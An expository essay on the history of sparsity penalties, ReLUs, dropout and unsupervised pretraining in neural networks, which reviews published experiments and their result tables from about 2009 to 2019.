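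Earlier results made learned filters look even less important. In 2009 Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun compared them with random filters in *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* Their learned filters came from Predictive Sparse Decomposition, which trains an encoder to approximate sparse codes in one pass. Their networks had two stages of filtering and pooling, and some also had contrast normalisation, which evens out the strength of nearby responses. All the networks below used rectification and trained on 30 images per category from Caltech-101.

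| Contrast normalisation | Filters adjusted using labels | Random filters | Sparsely learned filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| yes | yes | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| no | no | 33.7% | 46.7% |
| no | yes | 59.5% | 60.5% |

Without contrast normalisation, sparse learning raised accuracy by 13 points when the filters stayed fixed. Training the filters on labels reduced that advantage to one point, even with only 30 labelled images per category.

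The near-tie in the top row probably reflects how small Caltech-101 is. On NORB, a dataset of photographed toys and figures, Jarrett and colleagues found that fixed random filters performed about as well as filters trained on labels when each category had few examples, but did worse as the number rose towards 4,860. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per category, close to the top of that range. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, written in 2011 and posted in 2016) reported 47.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fixed random filters and 70.5% after training the same kind of network on labels. Sparse pretraining before the supervised stage raised the latter to 74.8%.

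These results gave researchers a reason to stop searching for a new sparse code for every image, since on clean images the search took a lot of computation and didn't improve accuracy. The results were not a reason to drop sparse pretraining, which uses the sparsity penalty to learn filters, the only use where the penalty seemed to help. But training on labels could do most of this too, so a network with as many labeled images as AlexNet had much less need for a sparse objective to learn its filters.

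### When sparse encoding did help

Around the same time, other researchers were getting better results with sparse encoding than without it. *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng, compared several encoders in 2011. As Rigamonti and colleagues summarise it, sparse coding worked well mainly because it is non-linear, and a much simpler rule, soft thresholding, came close to matching it except when labels were very scarce. Soft thresholding subtracts a constant α from the size of every filter response and replaces any negative result with zero. It takes little compute but still makes the code sparse. Setting α to zero lowered the accuracy of Coates and Ng's system on CIFAR-10 from 78.18% to 75.80% with 1,600 filters.

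The 2014 paper attributes the disagreement to redundancy. Coates and Ng cut each image into overlapping patches, one pixel apart, and encoded every patch separately, so a single edge appears in dozens of patches. Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010) had already pointed out in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* that encoding overlapping patches separately gives highly redundant codes. To test the idea, Rigamonti and colleagues ran Coates and Ng's program on overlapping and non-overlapping patches, using 900 filters and greyscale images.

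| Threshold α | Overlapping patches | Separate patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.08% | 46.90% |
| 0.25 | 73.15% | 42.38% |
| 1 | 74.65% | 40.12% |

Raising the threshold improved results by more than four points where patches overlapped and worsened them by nearly seven where they did not. Rigamonti and colleagues concluded that sparsity is useful when features are redundant, because it removes weak, repeated responses.

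Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though. When Rigamonti and colleagues cut the training set to 500 images per category, thresholding helped even with separate patches, raising accuracy from 32.51% to 35.75%. That agrees with Coates and Ng's finding about scarce labels and with sparse coding's good results on STL-10. Calling the redundancy artificial is also a little misleading. Separate patches lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, so nobody building a patch-based system would have chosen them, and sparsity helped in the version people actually used. However, Rigamonti and colleagues' best system, which used plain convolution and a more flexible SVM, reached 75.18% on greyscale images without any thresholding, which weakens the case for sparsity.

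The most favourable results for sparse coding came from systems built on hand-designed descriptors. *Learning Mid-Level Features for Recognition* (Boureau, Bach and colleagues, 2010) tested different combinations of coding and pooling steps in such systems. Boureau's doctoral thesis, *Learning Hierarchical Feature Extractors For Image Recognition* (2012), includes this work and reports a "robust superiority of sparse coding". On Caltech-101, with 15 training images per category and average pooling, sparse coding did best at every dictionary size and with both classifiers. In a table of published Caltech-101 results compiled by Jarrett and colleagues, Boureau's system scores 75.7%, against 64.6% for an earlier one that used vector quantisation. The two systems differed in more than their codes, so the 11-point difference can't be attributed to the coding step alone.

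Vector quantisation assigns each descriptor to the closest entry in the dictionary. This gives a code with one non-zero entry, the sparsest possible, so sparse coding beat a sparser method in this comparison. Boureau also tested soft quantisation, which spreads a descriptor over many entries according to how close they are, and it performed between the other two. That result favours a sparse code over a denser one. But neither kind of quantisation is plain filtering, the alternative tested in Lausanne, and the comparison used 15 images per category, the kind of setting in which Coates and Ng also found that full sparse coding had an advantage.

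### From shallow pipelines to deep networks

In all the comparisons of encoders, the codes were unsupervised. The optimisation selected coefficients to reconstruct the image, and a background can take more coefficients to reconstruct than the object in front of it. In a supervised network with a penalty on its activations, the classification loss and the penalty act on the same weights, so the network can learn to turn off the units that matter least for the label. Rigamonti and colleagues allowed for this in their 2011 paper by limiting their claim to sparsity that is not "tailored in a discriminative fashion". This caution was reasonable, because Jarrett and colleagues found in the same year that an L1 penalty on activations improved small networks trained entirely on labels.

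Depth also changes the problem. The Lausanne experiments used a one-layer encoder whose filters stayed fixed after the unlabelled stage, so training the classifier could not change the features. In a deep network, every layer can adjust to the activations it receives, and an L1 penalty can act on several layers at once. The penalty might help more there by limiting overfitting, or hurt more by discarding details that a later layer needs. The 2010 report named multi-layer systems as an obvious next place to test sparsity.

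## Sparsity penalties in supervised networks with ReLUs and dropout

Adding a sparsity penalty to a supervised network with ReLUs and dropout takes only one more term in the loss, so it was easy to test whether sparse activations helped classification. Few people published a comparison of networks with and without the penalty, and the two clearest attempts both used the MNIST digits.

### A new ReLU layer is half zeros

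A ReLU network is sparse before training. Each unit computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the bias b usually starts at zero, and outputs zero if z is negative. If the starting weights are random and symmetric around zero, any set of weights is as likely as the same set with every sign flipped. Flipping the signs turns z into −z, so positive and negative values of z are equally likely for any input. In a layer of 1,000 independent units, the share of zeros for a given input will nearly always be between 45% and 55%. The same argument applies to the next layer, which has its own random weights.

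Training then changes the share of ReLU outputs that are zero, largely through the biases. *How far can we go without convolution* (Lin, Memisevic and Konda, 2015) points out that z, the sum that enters the ReLU, is roughly normally distributed because it has many terms. If the unit's inputs average zero, the mean of z is the bias. Half the outputs are then zero when the bias is zero, 84% when it is one standard deviation below zero, and 16% when it is one standard deviation above.

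Krizhevsky and colleagues chose AlexNet's ReLUs and initial biases to speed up learning, and were clearly not trying to get zeros. They set the biases to 1 in five of the seven hidden layers, so more than half the units in those layers began active. Positive total inputs speed up the early stages of learning, whereas a ReLU with a negative total input passes back no gradient (which determines the direction each weight moves). They used ReLUs because a four-layer ReLU network reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster than one with tanh units, which use an S-shaped function similar to the sigmoid. Training could lower the biases later, so we can't tell from their starting values how sparse the finished network was.

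### Two hundred networks with different L1 penalties

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio did want zeros. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* they trained ReLU networks with an L1 penalty on the activations:

loss = −log P(correct label) + λ Σ hᵢ

A ReLU's activation hᵢ is never negative, so the L1 penalty is the sum of the activations. It pushes every active unit toward zero with the same force, λ, and stops once the unit reaches zero. Glorot and colleagues used the penalty to encourage sparsity, but also because they worried that ReLU activations, which have no upper limit, could grow large enough to cause numerical problems.

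Glorot and colleagues trained 200 networks on MNIST, without pretraining, using values of the penalty weight λ from 0 to 0.01, and compared each network's test error with its share of activations that were exactly zero. Networks with 70% to almost 85% zeros performed about equally well, and the error rose only beyond that. They had expected such a limit, since too much sparsity leaves a network with too few working units.

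Counting zero activations was a better way to measure sparsity than relying on the penalty coefficient λ. A ReLU network can halve all the activations in a layer and double the weights applied to them, which halves that layer's penalty but leaves the predictions and the number of zeros unchanged. The same problem occurs in sparse coding when the dictionary's atoms have no fixed length.

The flat error between 70% and 85% sparsity is the best direct evidence from before AlexNet that a sparsity penalty added nothing to a supervised ReLU network. It also suggests that moderate penalties did no harm. But a penalty that leaves the error unchanged still needs tuning, which is reason enough for most people to omit it. The main weakness of this evidence is that MNIST is an easy dataset, and a penalty might have helped more on a harder task with fewer labels. These networks also had no dropout.

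On four image datasets, Glorot and colleagues measured these average shares of exact zeros in the hidden layers:

| Dataset | Content | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 83.4% |
| NORB | photographed toys on cluttered backgrounds | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 72.0% |
| NISTP | distorted handwritten characters | 68.0% |

The networks in the main experiments had an L1 penalty with λ = 0.001, so some of the zeros in these figures came from the penalty rather than from ReLUs alone. The table doesn't show how many. Training also doesn't always increase sparsity. On restaurant reviews, a network with one hidden layer ended with only 28.9% zeros despite its penalty, well below the half it would have started with.

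Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, provide a cleaner measurement from speech recognition networks trained on 300 hours of telephone conversations with no pretraining, dropout or penalty of any kind. In the last hidden layer of a four-layer ReLU network, the average unit was active for only 11% of inputs, so about 89% of the activations were zero. Activity was also spread fairly evenly across the units, with different units active for different inputs. Without a penalty, the network had developed roughly the pattern that the KL sparsity penalty is meant to produce, in which every unit is active some of the time and none is active all the time.

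The speech networks also had little need for a sparsity penalty to prevent overfitting. Maas and colleagues found that the loss on held-out speech stayed close to the training loss, and concluded that the task needed no regularisation.

### Dropout against the KL penalty

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) contains the most direct comparison between dropout and a sparsity penalty, in a table of six results. They trained the same ReLU network, with hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 units, on MNIST with different kinds of regularisation. They chose the settings for each, including the target sparsity, on a separate validation set. In the table, L2 means weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, and max-norm limits the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights.

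| Regularisation | Test error | Wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.62% | 162 |
| L2 and L1, with L1 only late in training | 1.60% | 160 |
| L2 and KL sparsity penalty | 1.55% | 155 |
| Max-norm | 1.35% | 135 |
| Dropout and L2 | 1.25% | 125 |
| Dropout and max-norm | 1.05% | 105 |

Adding the KL penalty to L2 corrected 7 images, while adding dropout to L2 corrected 37, about five times as many. The best combination, dropout with max-norm, made 57 fewer errors than L2 alone, but that comparison is less fair because it also replaces L2 with max-norm. The L1 row probably refers to a penalty on weights, not activations, because Srivastava and colleagues introduce it as the lasso.

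The KL penalty's small benefit of seven images may be luck. The table has no error bars, but elsewhere in the paper a similar network with dropout varied by about ±4 images across ten random starts. With that much variation, two single runs could easily differ by 7 images but are very unlikely to differ by 37, so dropout's advantage on this dataset is probably real.

The table has no row for dropout combined with the KL penalty, the result that matters most here. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two only as alternatives, and dropout won easily. Anyone reading the table in 2014 would have had to guess whether a sparsity penalty would still help a network that already had dropout. Dropout left 105 errors, and the penalty had removed only 7 from a much weaker network, so few readers would have bothered to check.

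### Dropout also makes activations sparser

Dropout temporarily sets some activations to zero, and Srivastava and colleagues found that it also changes the others. They trained two autoencoders on MNIST, one with dropout and one without, each with a single hidden layer of 256 ReLUs. They then examined the activations on test images with dropout switched off. The mean activation was about 2.0 in the autoencoder trained without dropout and 0.7 in the one trained with it.

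The distribution of activations is better evidence of sparsity than a lower mean, because a network can lower the mean by shrinking all its activations and compensating with larger weights. With dropout, the distribution had a sharp peak at zero and very few high values, while without dropout much of it lay well away from zero. These results came from autoencoders, but Lin, Memisevic and Konda found the same effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The classifiers' hidden layers became sparser with depth, and dropout made them sparser still.

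It is tempting to conclude that dropout is a sparsity penalty in disguise. The simplest case that can be worked out exactly suggests otherwise. Take linear regression, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum of inputs xⱼ, and let dropout keep each input with probability p. Write rⱼ for a random variable that is 1 if input j survives and 0 if not. The average of a squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, and each rⱼ has variance p(1 − p), so the expected error on one example is

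E[(y − Σ rⱼxⱼwⱼ)²] = (y − p Σ xⱼwⱼ)² + p(1 − p) Σ xⱼ²wⱼ²

Writing vⱼ = pwⱼ for the scaled-down weights that dropout uses at test time gives

(y − Σ xⱼvⱼ)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σ xⱼ²vⱼ²

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is an L2 penalty that scales each squared weight by the squared size of its input. The factor in front of the penalty is 1 when p = ½ and grows as dropout removes more inputs. The formula does not penalise the absolute value of activations, and linear regression has no activations to make sparse, since its inputs are fixed.

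In a deep network the xⱼ would be the activations of the layer below, which training can change. The formula then holds only loosely, but the penalty it describes is still very different from L1. Suppose a prediction needs a total contribution of 1. If one unit supplies all of it, the dropout term with p = ½ is 1² = 1. If two units supply half each, it is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Dropout therefore favours spreading the contribution over more units, so that losing one changes the prediction less. With outgoing weights of 1, an L1 penalty on the activations would be 1 in both cases.

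So the sparser activations need another explanation. Srivastava and colleagues call them a side effect of dropout. They also observed that units trained with dropout detected recognisable strokes, edges and spots, while units trained without it made sense only in combination. A unit that detects a stroke in one part of the image has nothing to respond to in most digits, which may explain the extra zeros.

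Sparsity doesn't seem to be the reason dropout works, either. Srivastava and colleagues also tried multiplying each activation by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, which adds noise without setting units to zero. This method had an error of 0.95% on MNIST, against 1.08% for ordinary dropout, and 12.5% against 12.6% on CIFAR-10, so the random zeros, at least, were not essential.

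### Making dropout sparser or denser

*Sparseout* (Khan and Stavness, 2019) reported a slightly different version of the experiment missing from the 2014 table. It generalised dropout so that one setting, q, controls how sparse the activations become. Instead of removing an activation a, the method subtracts |a| raised to the power q/2 and enlarges the surviving activations to keep the average the same. At q = 2 this is ordinary dropout. In the linear case, the method amounts to a penalty on activations raised to the power q, so values of q below 2 encourage sparsity and values above 2 discourage it. In an autoencoder, measured sparsity changed as predicted.

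They then trained a wide residual network, a much deeper successor to AlexNet that still used ReLUs, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have ten and 100 categories respectively.

| Regularisation | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1.5 (sparsest) | 7.58% | 25.87% |
| q = 1.85 | 5.92% | 24.65% |
| q = 2 (equivalent to dropout) | 4.72% | 21.91% |
| Ordinary dropout | 4.59% | 21.66% |
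| q = 2.5 (densest) | 3.63% | 19.07% |

On both datasets, error increased with sparsity. But q changes the noise as well as the sparsity, so some of the increase may come from rougher noise. With q = 1.5, for example, an activation of 0.25 drops by 0.35 and becomes negative, whereas dropout would only set it to zero. The gain at the dense end is also less impressive because an earlier paper had already reported 3.89% and 18.85% for the same architecture with ordinary dropout.

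Khan and Stavness found the opposite with text. They trained recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to predict the next word, and scored them by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are. On a standard collection of newspaper text, perplexity was 60.57 with a sparser setting, 62.13 with dropout and 62.70 with a denser setting. A second collection gave the same order. They suggest that sparse activations suit language, which has a large vocabulary but few words present at a time, better than they suit small, detailed images. The difference in perplexity is modest, and they tested only one type of network for each kind of data, so the architecture could explain why text and images gave opposite results. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about generalising from image benchmarks, which supplied most of the evidence researchers had when they stopped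 using sparsity penalties.

### Did implicit sparsity replace the explicit kind?

ReLU networks become sparse without a sparsity penalty, as Maas and colleagues measured in speech and Lin, Memisevic and Konda in image classifiers. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (Shi and Chu, 2017) also reports highly sparse ReLU outputs in several popular convolutional networks. These results support only part of the popular explanation that ReLUs and dropout made sparsity penalties redundant by producing sparsity without one.

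The other half is the assumption that these zeros gave networks the benefit that the penalty once had. If so, removing them should have made networks less accurate.

Glorot and colleagues found some support for this in 2011. They replaced the ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve that approaches zero but never reaches it. Without pretraining, softplus did worse than the ReLU on all four image datasets. On NORB, its error was 17.68%, compared with 16.40% for the ReLU. The NORB error fell with each step as they sharpened the curve towards the ReLU's corner. After pretraining, the results were mixed. Besides lacking exact zeros, softplus also differs from the ReLU by outputting about 0.69 when its input is zero, so every unit in a new network starts partly on.

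Later alternatives to the ReLU gave up exact zeros and performed about as well. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative totals by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, which lets some gradient through. In the speech networks of Maas and colleagues, it had a word error rate of 23.7%, against 23.6% for the standard ReLU and 25.9% for tanh. This shows that zeros don't have to be exact, but on its own it is weak evidence against sparsity. A total of −1 becomes −0.01, which is close enough to zero to count as inactive, and the leaky units were positive for almost the same share of inputs as the standard ones.

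Xu, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Evaluation of Rectified Activations in Convolutional Network*, compared several variants of the ReLU on image classification and found that a non-zero slope for negative inputs consistently helped. They described their findings as "negative on the common belief that sparsity is the key" to the ReLU's performance. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) let the network learn the slope, a variant called the parametric ReLU, and reached 4.94% top-5 error on the 2012 ImageNet data. They also introduced a better way to set the starting weights, so the result can't be attributed to the new activation function alone.

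Maxout is a stronger test because its activations are not sparse. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest, with no floor at zero. *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) described the resulting representation as "not sparse at all". With dropout, maxout set records on four image benchmarks, including 11.68% error on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Srivastava and colleagues reached 12.61% with ReLUs and dropout in every layer.

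Goodfellow and colleagues checked whether better preprocessing or larger networks explained maxout's results. They trained maxout and ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with the same preprocessing and a range of training settings, and maxout still had a clear advantage. A ReLU network came close only when it had several times as many units and parameters. On CIFAR-100, though, ReLUs with dropout in every layer had 37.20% error against maxout's 38.57%, so maxout, whose activations are dense, did not always do better. Maxout also keeps a kind of sparsity during learning, since only the largest sum in each unit receives a gradient. This gives some support to the view that competition matters more than zero activations.

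Batch normalisation probably did the most to separate accuracy from sparsity. It rescales each layer's inputs using their average and spread over the current batch of training examples. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) reported that it also reduced overfitting, in some cases enough to make dropout unnecessary. According to *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025), Pretorius and colleagues found that fully connected networks trained with it tended to have less sparse activations but generalise better. If implicit sparsity had been serving the purpose of the explicit penalty, a popular method that reduced that sparsity should have revived some interest in the penalty.

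Lin, Memisevic and Konda, whose measurements are among the best evidence that implicit sparsity exists, thought this sparsity was partly a problem. A ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back, so a weight leading into a unit that is off 80% of the time is trained on only 20% of the data. This is a problem for fully connected networks but not for convolutional ones, which apply each filter to thousands of patches per image. They therefore put a dense layer of 1,000 linear units between two sparse layers of 4,000 ReLUs. On CIFAR-10, with no convolution, this network reached 56.84% accuracy and beat every pure ReLU network they tried. Better gradients may not fully explain the improvement, because the linear layer also halves the number of weights between the two ReLU layers, from 16 million to 8 million. The design is also a compromise, since the ReLU layers stayed sparse.

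The evidence better supports the view that image classifiers didn't need sparse activations at all than the view that ReLUs and dropout replaced sparsity penalties. ReLUs and dropout did leave networks sparse, so a researcher who wanted sparse activations could reasonably have thought a penalty was no longer necessary. But networks with dense activations were just as accurate on images, and often more so.

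### Local response normalisation

AlexNet did contain one component that made units compete, the local response normalisation in its first two layers. It rescaled each activation after the ReLU:

bᵢ = aᵢ / (2 + 0.0001 · Σ aⱼ²)^0.75

Here aᵢ is the activation of filter i, bᵢ is the normalised result, and the sum runs over five adjacent filters at the same position, including filter i. If one filter has an activation of 100 and its neighbours are at zero, its result is about 44. If all five have activations of 100, each result is about 23. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared this to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons in the brain suppress their neighbours.

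Sparse coding also makes its atoms compete, but it has little else in common with local response normalisation, which never turns a positive activation into a zero and adds nothing to the loss. In sparse coding, atoms compete when they can account for the same part of the input, whereas AlexNet's filters competed with whichever filters were adjacent in an arbitrary order fixed before training. Hinton and colleagues used nearly the same normalisation formula in their first dropout paper and similarly described its purpose as encouraging competition for large activations.

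Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that local response normalization lowered AlexNet's top-1 error by 1.4 percentage points and its top-5 error by 1.2. In a smaller network on CIFAR-10, it cut the error from 13% to 11%. No one had reported gains this large from a sparsity penalty in a ReLU network.

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, trained an 11-layer VGG network with and without local response normalisation. On ImageNet's validation images, top-1 error was 29.7% with normalisation and 29.6% without it, and top-5 error was 10.5% and 10.4% respectively. They noted that normalisation also used more memory and computing time, and left it out of all their deeper networks.

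*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) also removed max-pooling, leaving little more than convolutional layers with ReLUs and dropout. Its best network had 9.08% error on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, lower than maxout and every other published result in its comparison. The paper didn't test normalisation separately, so the clean comparison is still the one in VGG, where normalisation, the last mechanism for competition between filters, made the network slower and no more accurate.

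## Experiments with and without unsupervised pretraining

Most sparsity penalties were applied during unsupervised pretraining, so their continued use depended largely on whether pretraining was still worthwhile. Several groups trained the same network with and without it and found that the benefit depended on the number of labelled examples, the type of unit and the size of the network.

### Two accounts of why pretraining helped

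The optimisation and regularisation accounts differ over how pretraining should affect error on the training examples. On the optimisation account, supervised training from random weights gets stuck at a poor solution or takes very long to reach a good one. Pretraining supplies a better start, so the network fits its training examples better. On the regularisation account, pretraining limits which solutions fine-tuning can reach. The network may then fit its training examples no better, or even worse, but it makes fewer mistakes on new ones.

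Erhan and colleagues tested both accounts, mainly on the MNIST digits, with sigmoid networks of one to five hidden layers. They pretrained some with denoising autoencoders and others with restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that learns how probable different inputs are. They used no sparsity penalty. Because the result of a single run can depend on chance, they repeated the main experiment up to 400 times with different random initial weights.

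With pretraining, test error fell steadily as the number of hidden layers increased from one to four. Without it, error rose after two layers, and the researchers could not train five-layer networks effectively.

The first experiment ruled out a simpler explanation, that pretraining helps only because it leaves the weights larger or more widely spread. New weights for each layer were drawn at random from the distribution of that layer's pretrained weights. They had the same distribution of sizes as the pretrained weights but no longer fitted together to form useful features.

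| Starting weights | Test error, one hidden layer | Test error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random weights with the pretrained distribution | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pretrained weights | 1.41% | 1.37% |

The redrawn weights did about as well as ordinary random ones, so the benefit came from what the features had learned.

Most of the remaining MNIST results supported the view that pretraining acts as a regulariser. When a pretrained and an unpretrained network had the same training loss, the pretrained one had the lower test loss. Pretraining also made small networks worse and large ones better, as one would expect of a regulariser. A small network has little room to overfit, and it performs worse if its few units learn features irrelevant to the labels. Earlier work by Bengio and others had seemed to contradict this view, because pretrained networks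 reached a lower training error when the top layer had only 20 units. But that experiment had stopped training early. When Erhan and colleagues trained the networks for longer, the pretrained ones had a higher training error but still had a lower test error.

Their most surprising result came from InfiniteMNIST, which produces an almost endless supply of labelled digits by distorting the originals. One group of networks received 10 million supervised updates, and another received 2.5 million unsupervised updates followed by 7.5 million supervised ones. A network trained on images that rarely repeat has little chance to overfit, so a regulariser should stop helping. The best setting for ordinary weight penalties was indeed zero. Pretraining still lowered the error, and in a one-layer network it lowered the training error too, as the optimisation account predicts.

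Erhan and colleagues reconciled these results by proposing that the earliest training examples steer a network into one region of possible solutions, which it rarely leaves later. In their account, pretraining determines that region, so its effect should last no matter how many labeled examples follow. If that were true in general, the growing supply of labeled data could not explain why researchers abandoned pretraining. But the InfiniteMNIST result came from one random initialization per model and distorted copies of 60,000 digits, and all the networks used sigmoid units.

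### ReLU networks had less to gain

*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* repeated the comparison a year later with ReLUs and with the older tanh units. The pretrained networks were stacks of denoising autoencoders. None of the networks was convolutional, which is one reason their errors on CIFAR-10 are so high.

| Dataset | Labelled training images | ReLU, no pretraining | ReLU, pretrained | Tanh, no pretraining | Tanh, pretrained |
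|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 1.43% | 1.20% | 1.57% | 1.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50.86% | 49.96% | 52.62% | 50.79% |
| NORB | 233,172 | 16.40% | 16.46% | 19.29% | 17.66% |
| NISTP | 81.9 million | 32.64% | 32.86% | 36.46% | 35.89% |

Pretraining improved the tanh networks on every dataset. Glorot and colleagues reported almost no improvement for the ReLU networks, which is accurate for NORB and NISTP but slightly understates the gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two datasets with the fewest labels. On MNIST, pretraining reduced the number of errors from 143 to 120.

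They then varied the number of labels, pretraining on all the NORB images and fine-tuning on labelled subsets of increasing size. With few labels, pretraining helped the ReLU networks a lot. The benefit shrank as the labelled set grew and disappeared once every image had a label. The tanh networks benefited at every size.

Plentiful labels alone did not make pretraining useless. On NORB, pretraining still improved a tanh network with 233,172 labels by 1.6 percentage points, but it did not improve a ReLU network with the same labels. The lasting benefit that Erhan's group saw with sigmoid units may therefore have arisen partly because those units are hard to train. Active ReLUs pass gradients back without shrinking them, which may have removed much of the difficulty that pretraining had been solving.

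Nair and Hinton had reported in 2010 that pretraining did improve a ReLU network, reducing its error on NORB from 17.6% to below 16%. Glorot and colleagues attributed the difference from their own result to the type of pretraining, since Nair and Hinton had used restricted Boltzmann machines. They also noted that their own network reached 16.4% without any pretraining, so part of Nair and Hinton's gain may reflect a weaker baseline. In November 2011, Jarrett and colleagues wrote that recent results suggested pretraining gave little improvement over purely supervised training with the right non-linear functions, though their own convolutional network gained about four points on CIFAR-10 from sparse pretraining.

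Unsupervised pretraining clearly helped ReLU networks on text when labels were few. Glorot and colleagues trained networks to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews, using 10,000 labelled reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. A three-layer network had a root mean squared error of 0.746 stars with pretraining and no lower than 0.833 without it.

All of these ReLU networks, pretrained or not, had an L1 penalty on their activations, the same penalty whose strength the group varied in a separate test on MNIST. Because the comparison removes pretraining but keeps the penalty, it gives a reason to drop only the pretraining.

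### How the benefit changed with the number of labels

By 2014, most leading image classifiers combined ReLUs with convolution, dropout and data augmentation. Paine and colleagues tested whether pretraining still improved that combination. Their network had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They pretrained the convolutional layers one at a time as an autoencoder that always reconstructed the original image, then fine-tuned the whole network.

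The autoencoder used ReLUs with every bias fixed at zero to keep it from simply copying its input. It had no sparsity penalty and used no sparse coding. The ReLUs still produced some zeros, but fixing the biases ruled out the negative values that can make a ReLU layer very sparse.

On CIFAR-10 they always pretrained on all 50,000 training images without labels, then fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 50,000 labelled ones. In their first experiment, the only augmentation was shifting the images slightly.

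| Labelled images | Unlabelled images per labelled one | Accuracy, no pretraining | Accuracy, pretrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 47.01% | 55.45% | +8.44 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 64.76% | 68.42% | +3.66 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 73.30% | 74.06% | +0.76 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 82.73% | 83.64% | +0.91 |

Most of the benefit had gone by the time a fifth of the images had labels.

In the main experiment, Paine and colleagues started from a network without pretraining, augmentation or dropout, then added each technique alone and in combination. With 50 unlabelled images per labelled one, the plain network scored 44.3%. Pretraining alone added 4.09 points, augmentation 2.67 and dropout 0.59. Those gains sum to 7.35 points, but all three techniques together added 15.86. Pretraining combined with either augmentation or dropout also added more than the sum of their separate gains. With so few labels,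 augmentation and dropout did not make up for the lack of pretraining, and they worked better in a network that had already learned useful filters.

When every image had a label, pretraining alone lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. The paper presents this as a surprising harm, on weak evidence. In the table above, the same ratio gave a gain of 0.91 points. The group's best networks, which used both augmentation and dropout, reached 86.44% accuracy with pretraining and 86.70% without. None of these results has error bars, and together they suggest an effect close to zero.

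The experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images from the effect of the number of labels. The unlabelled set always had 50,000 images, so reducing the ratio meant adding labels. The results don't show whether pretraining would help a network trained on 50,000 labelled and 2.5 million unlabelled images, which would also have the favourable ratio of 50 to 1.

STL-10, which has 100 unlabelled images for each labelled one, provided a second test. Paine and colleagues averaged their results over the benchmark's ten standard training sets. In a network that already used dropout and basic augmentation, pretraining raised accuracy by 3.87 points, from 62.01% to 65.88%. When they added colour augmentation, the gain from pretraining shrank by more than half, to 1.69 points (from 68.51% to 70.20%).

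The pretrained network with colour augmentation also did better than NOMP, the best sparse coding method in the comparison, which scored 67.9%. Pretraining could evidently make good use of unlabelled images without a sparsity penalty. The comparison does not show whether a penalty would have helped or hurt, because the autoencoder and NOMP differ in almost everything else too.

Pretraining also helped in language, where the datasets were larger. In *On the Effective Use of Pretraining for Natural Language Inference*, Cases, Luong and Potts (2017) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 550,000 labelled pairs. The best accuracy was 76.1% with random starting vectors for the words and 82.1% with vectors that other researchers had learned from unlabelled text. Half a million labels would have been a large set for an image benchmark before ImageNet, but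 one of the two sets of pretrained vectors came from 840 billion words of text. There was so much more unlabelled data that it still helped a lot, as it did again when pretraining returned with large language models.

### What AlexNet's designers expected

Krizhevsky and colleagues left unsupervised pretraining out of AlexNet only "to simplify our experiments". They thought it would help, especially if more computing power let them build a much larger network without a matching increase in labelled data.

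Le and colleagues had just tested sparse pretraining under similar conditions. Their ImageNet experiment included a control, a copy of their billion-weight network that started from random weights and learned only from labels.

| ImageNet version | Labelled training images | No pretraining | Sparse pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 categories | about 4.5 million | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 22,000 categories | about 7 million | 13.6% | 15.8% |

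Here sparse pretraining clearly improved accuracy, by 3.1 and 2.2 points, even with millions of labels. But Le's network had much more to learn from each label than AlexNet did. On the larger version, it had roughly 140 weights per labelled image, compared with about 50 for AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. It also didn't share filters, so it had to learn an edge detector separately for each part of the image, and its filters had linear outputs instead of ReLUs.

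The smaller version of ImageNet also allows a fairly direct comparison with AlexNet, because both groups trained on half of its nearly nine million images and tested on the other half. AlexNet, with one additional convolutional layer and no pretraining, reached 32.6% accuracy. Switching to AlexNet's kind of network therefore added more than 13 points to the pretrained network's accuracy, while sparse pretraining had added about 3. A researcher with limited time in late 2012 had good reason to build on AlexNet first, even if they believed that pretraining would improve it.

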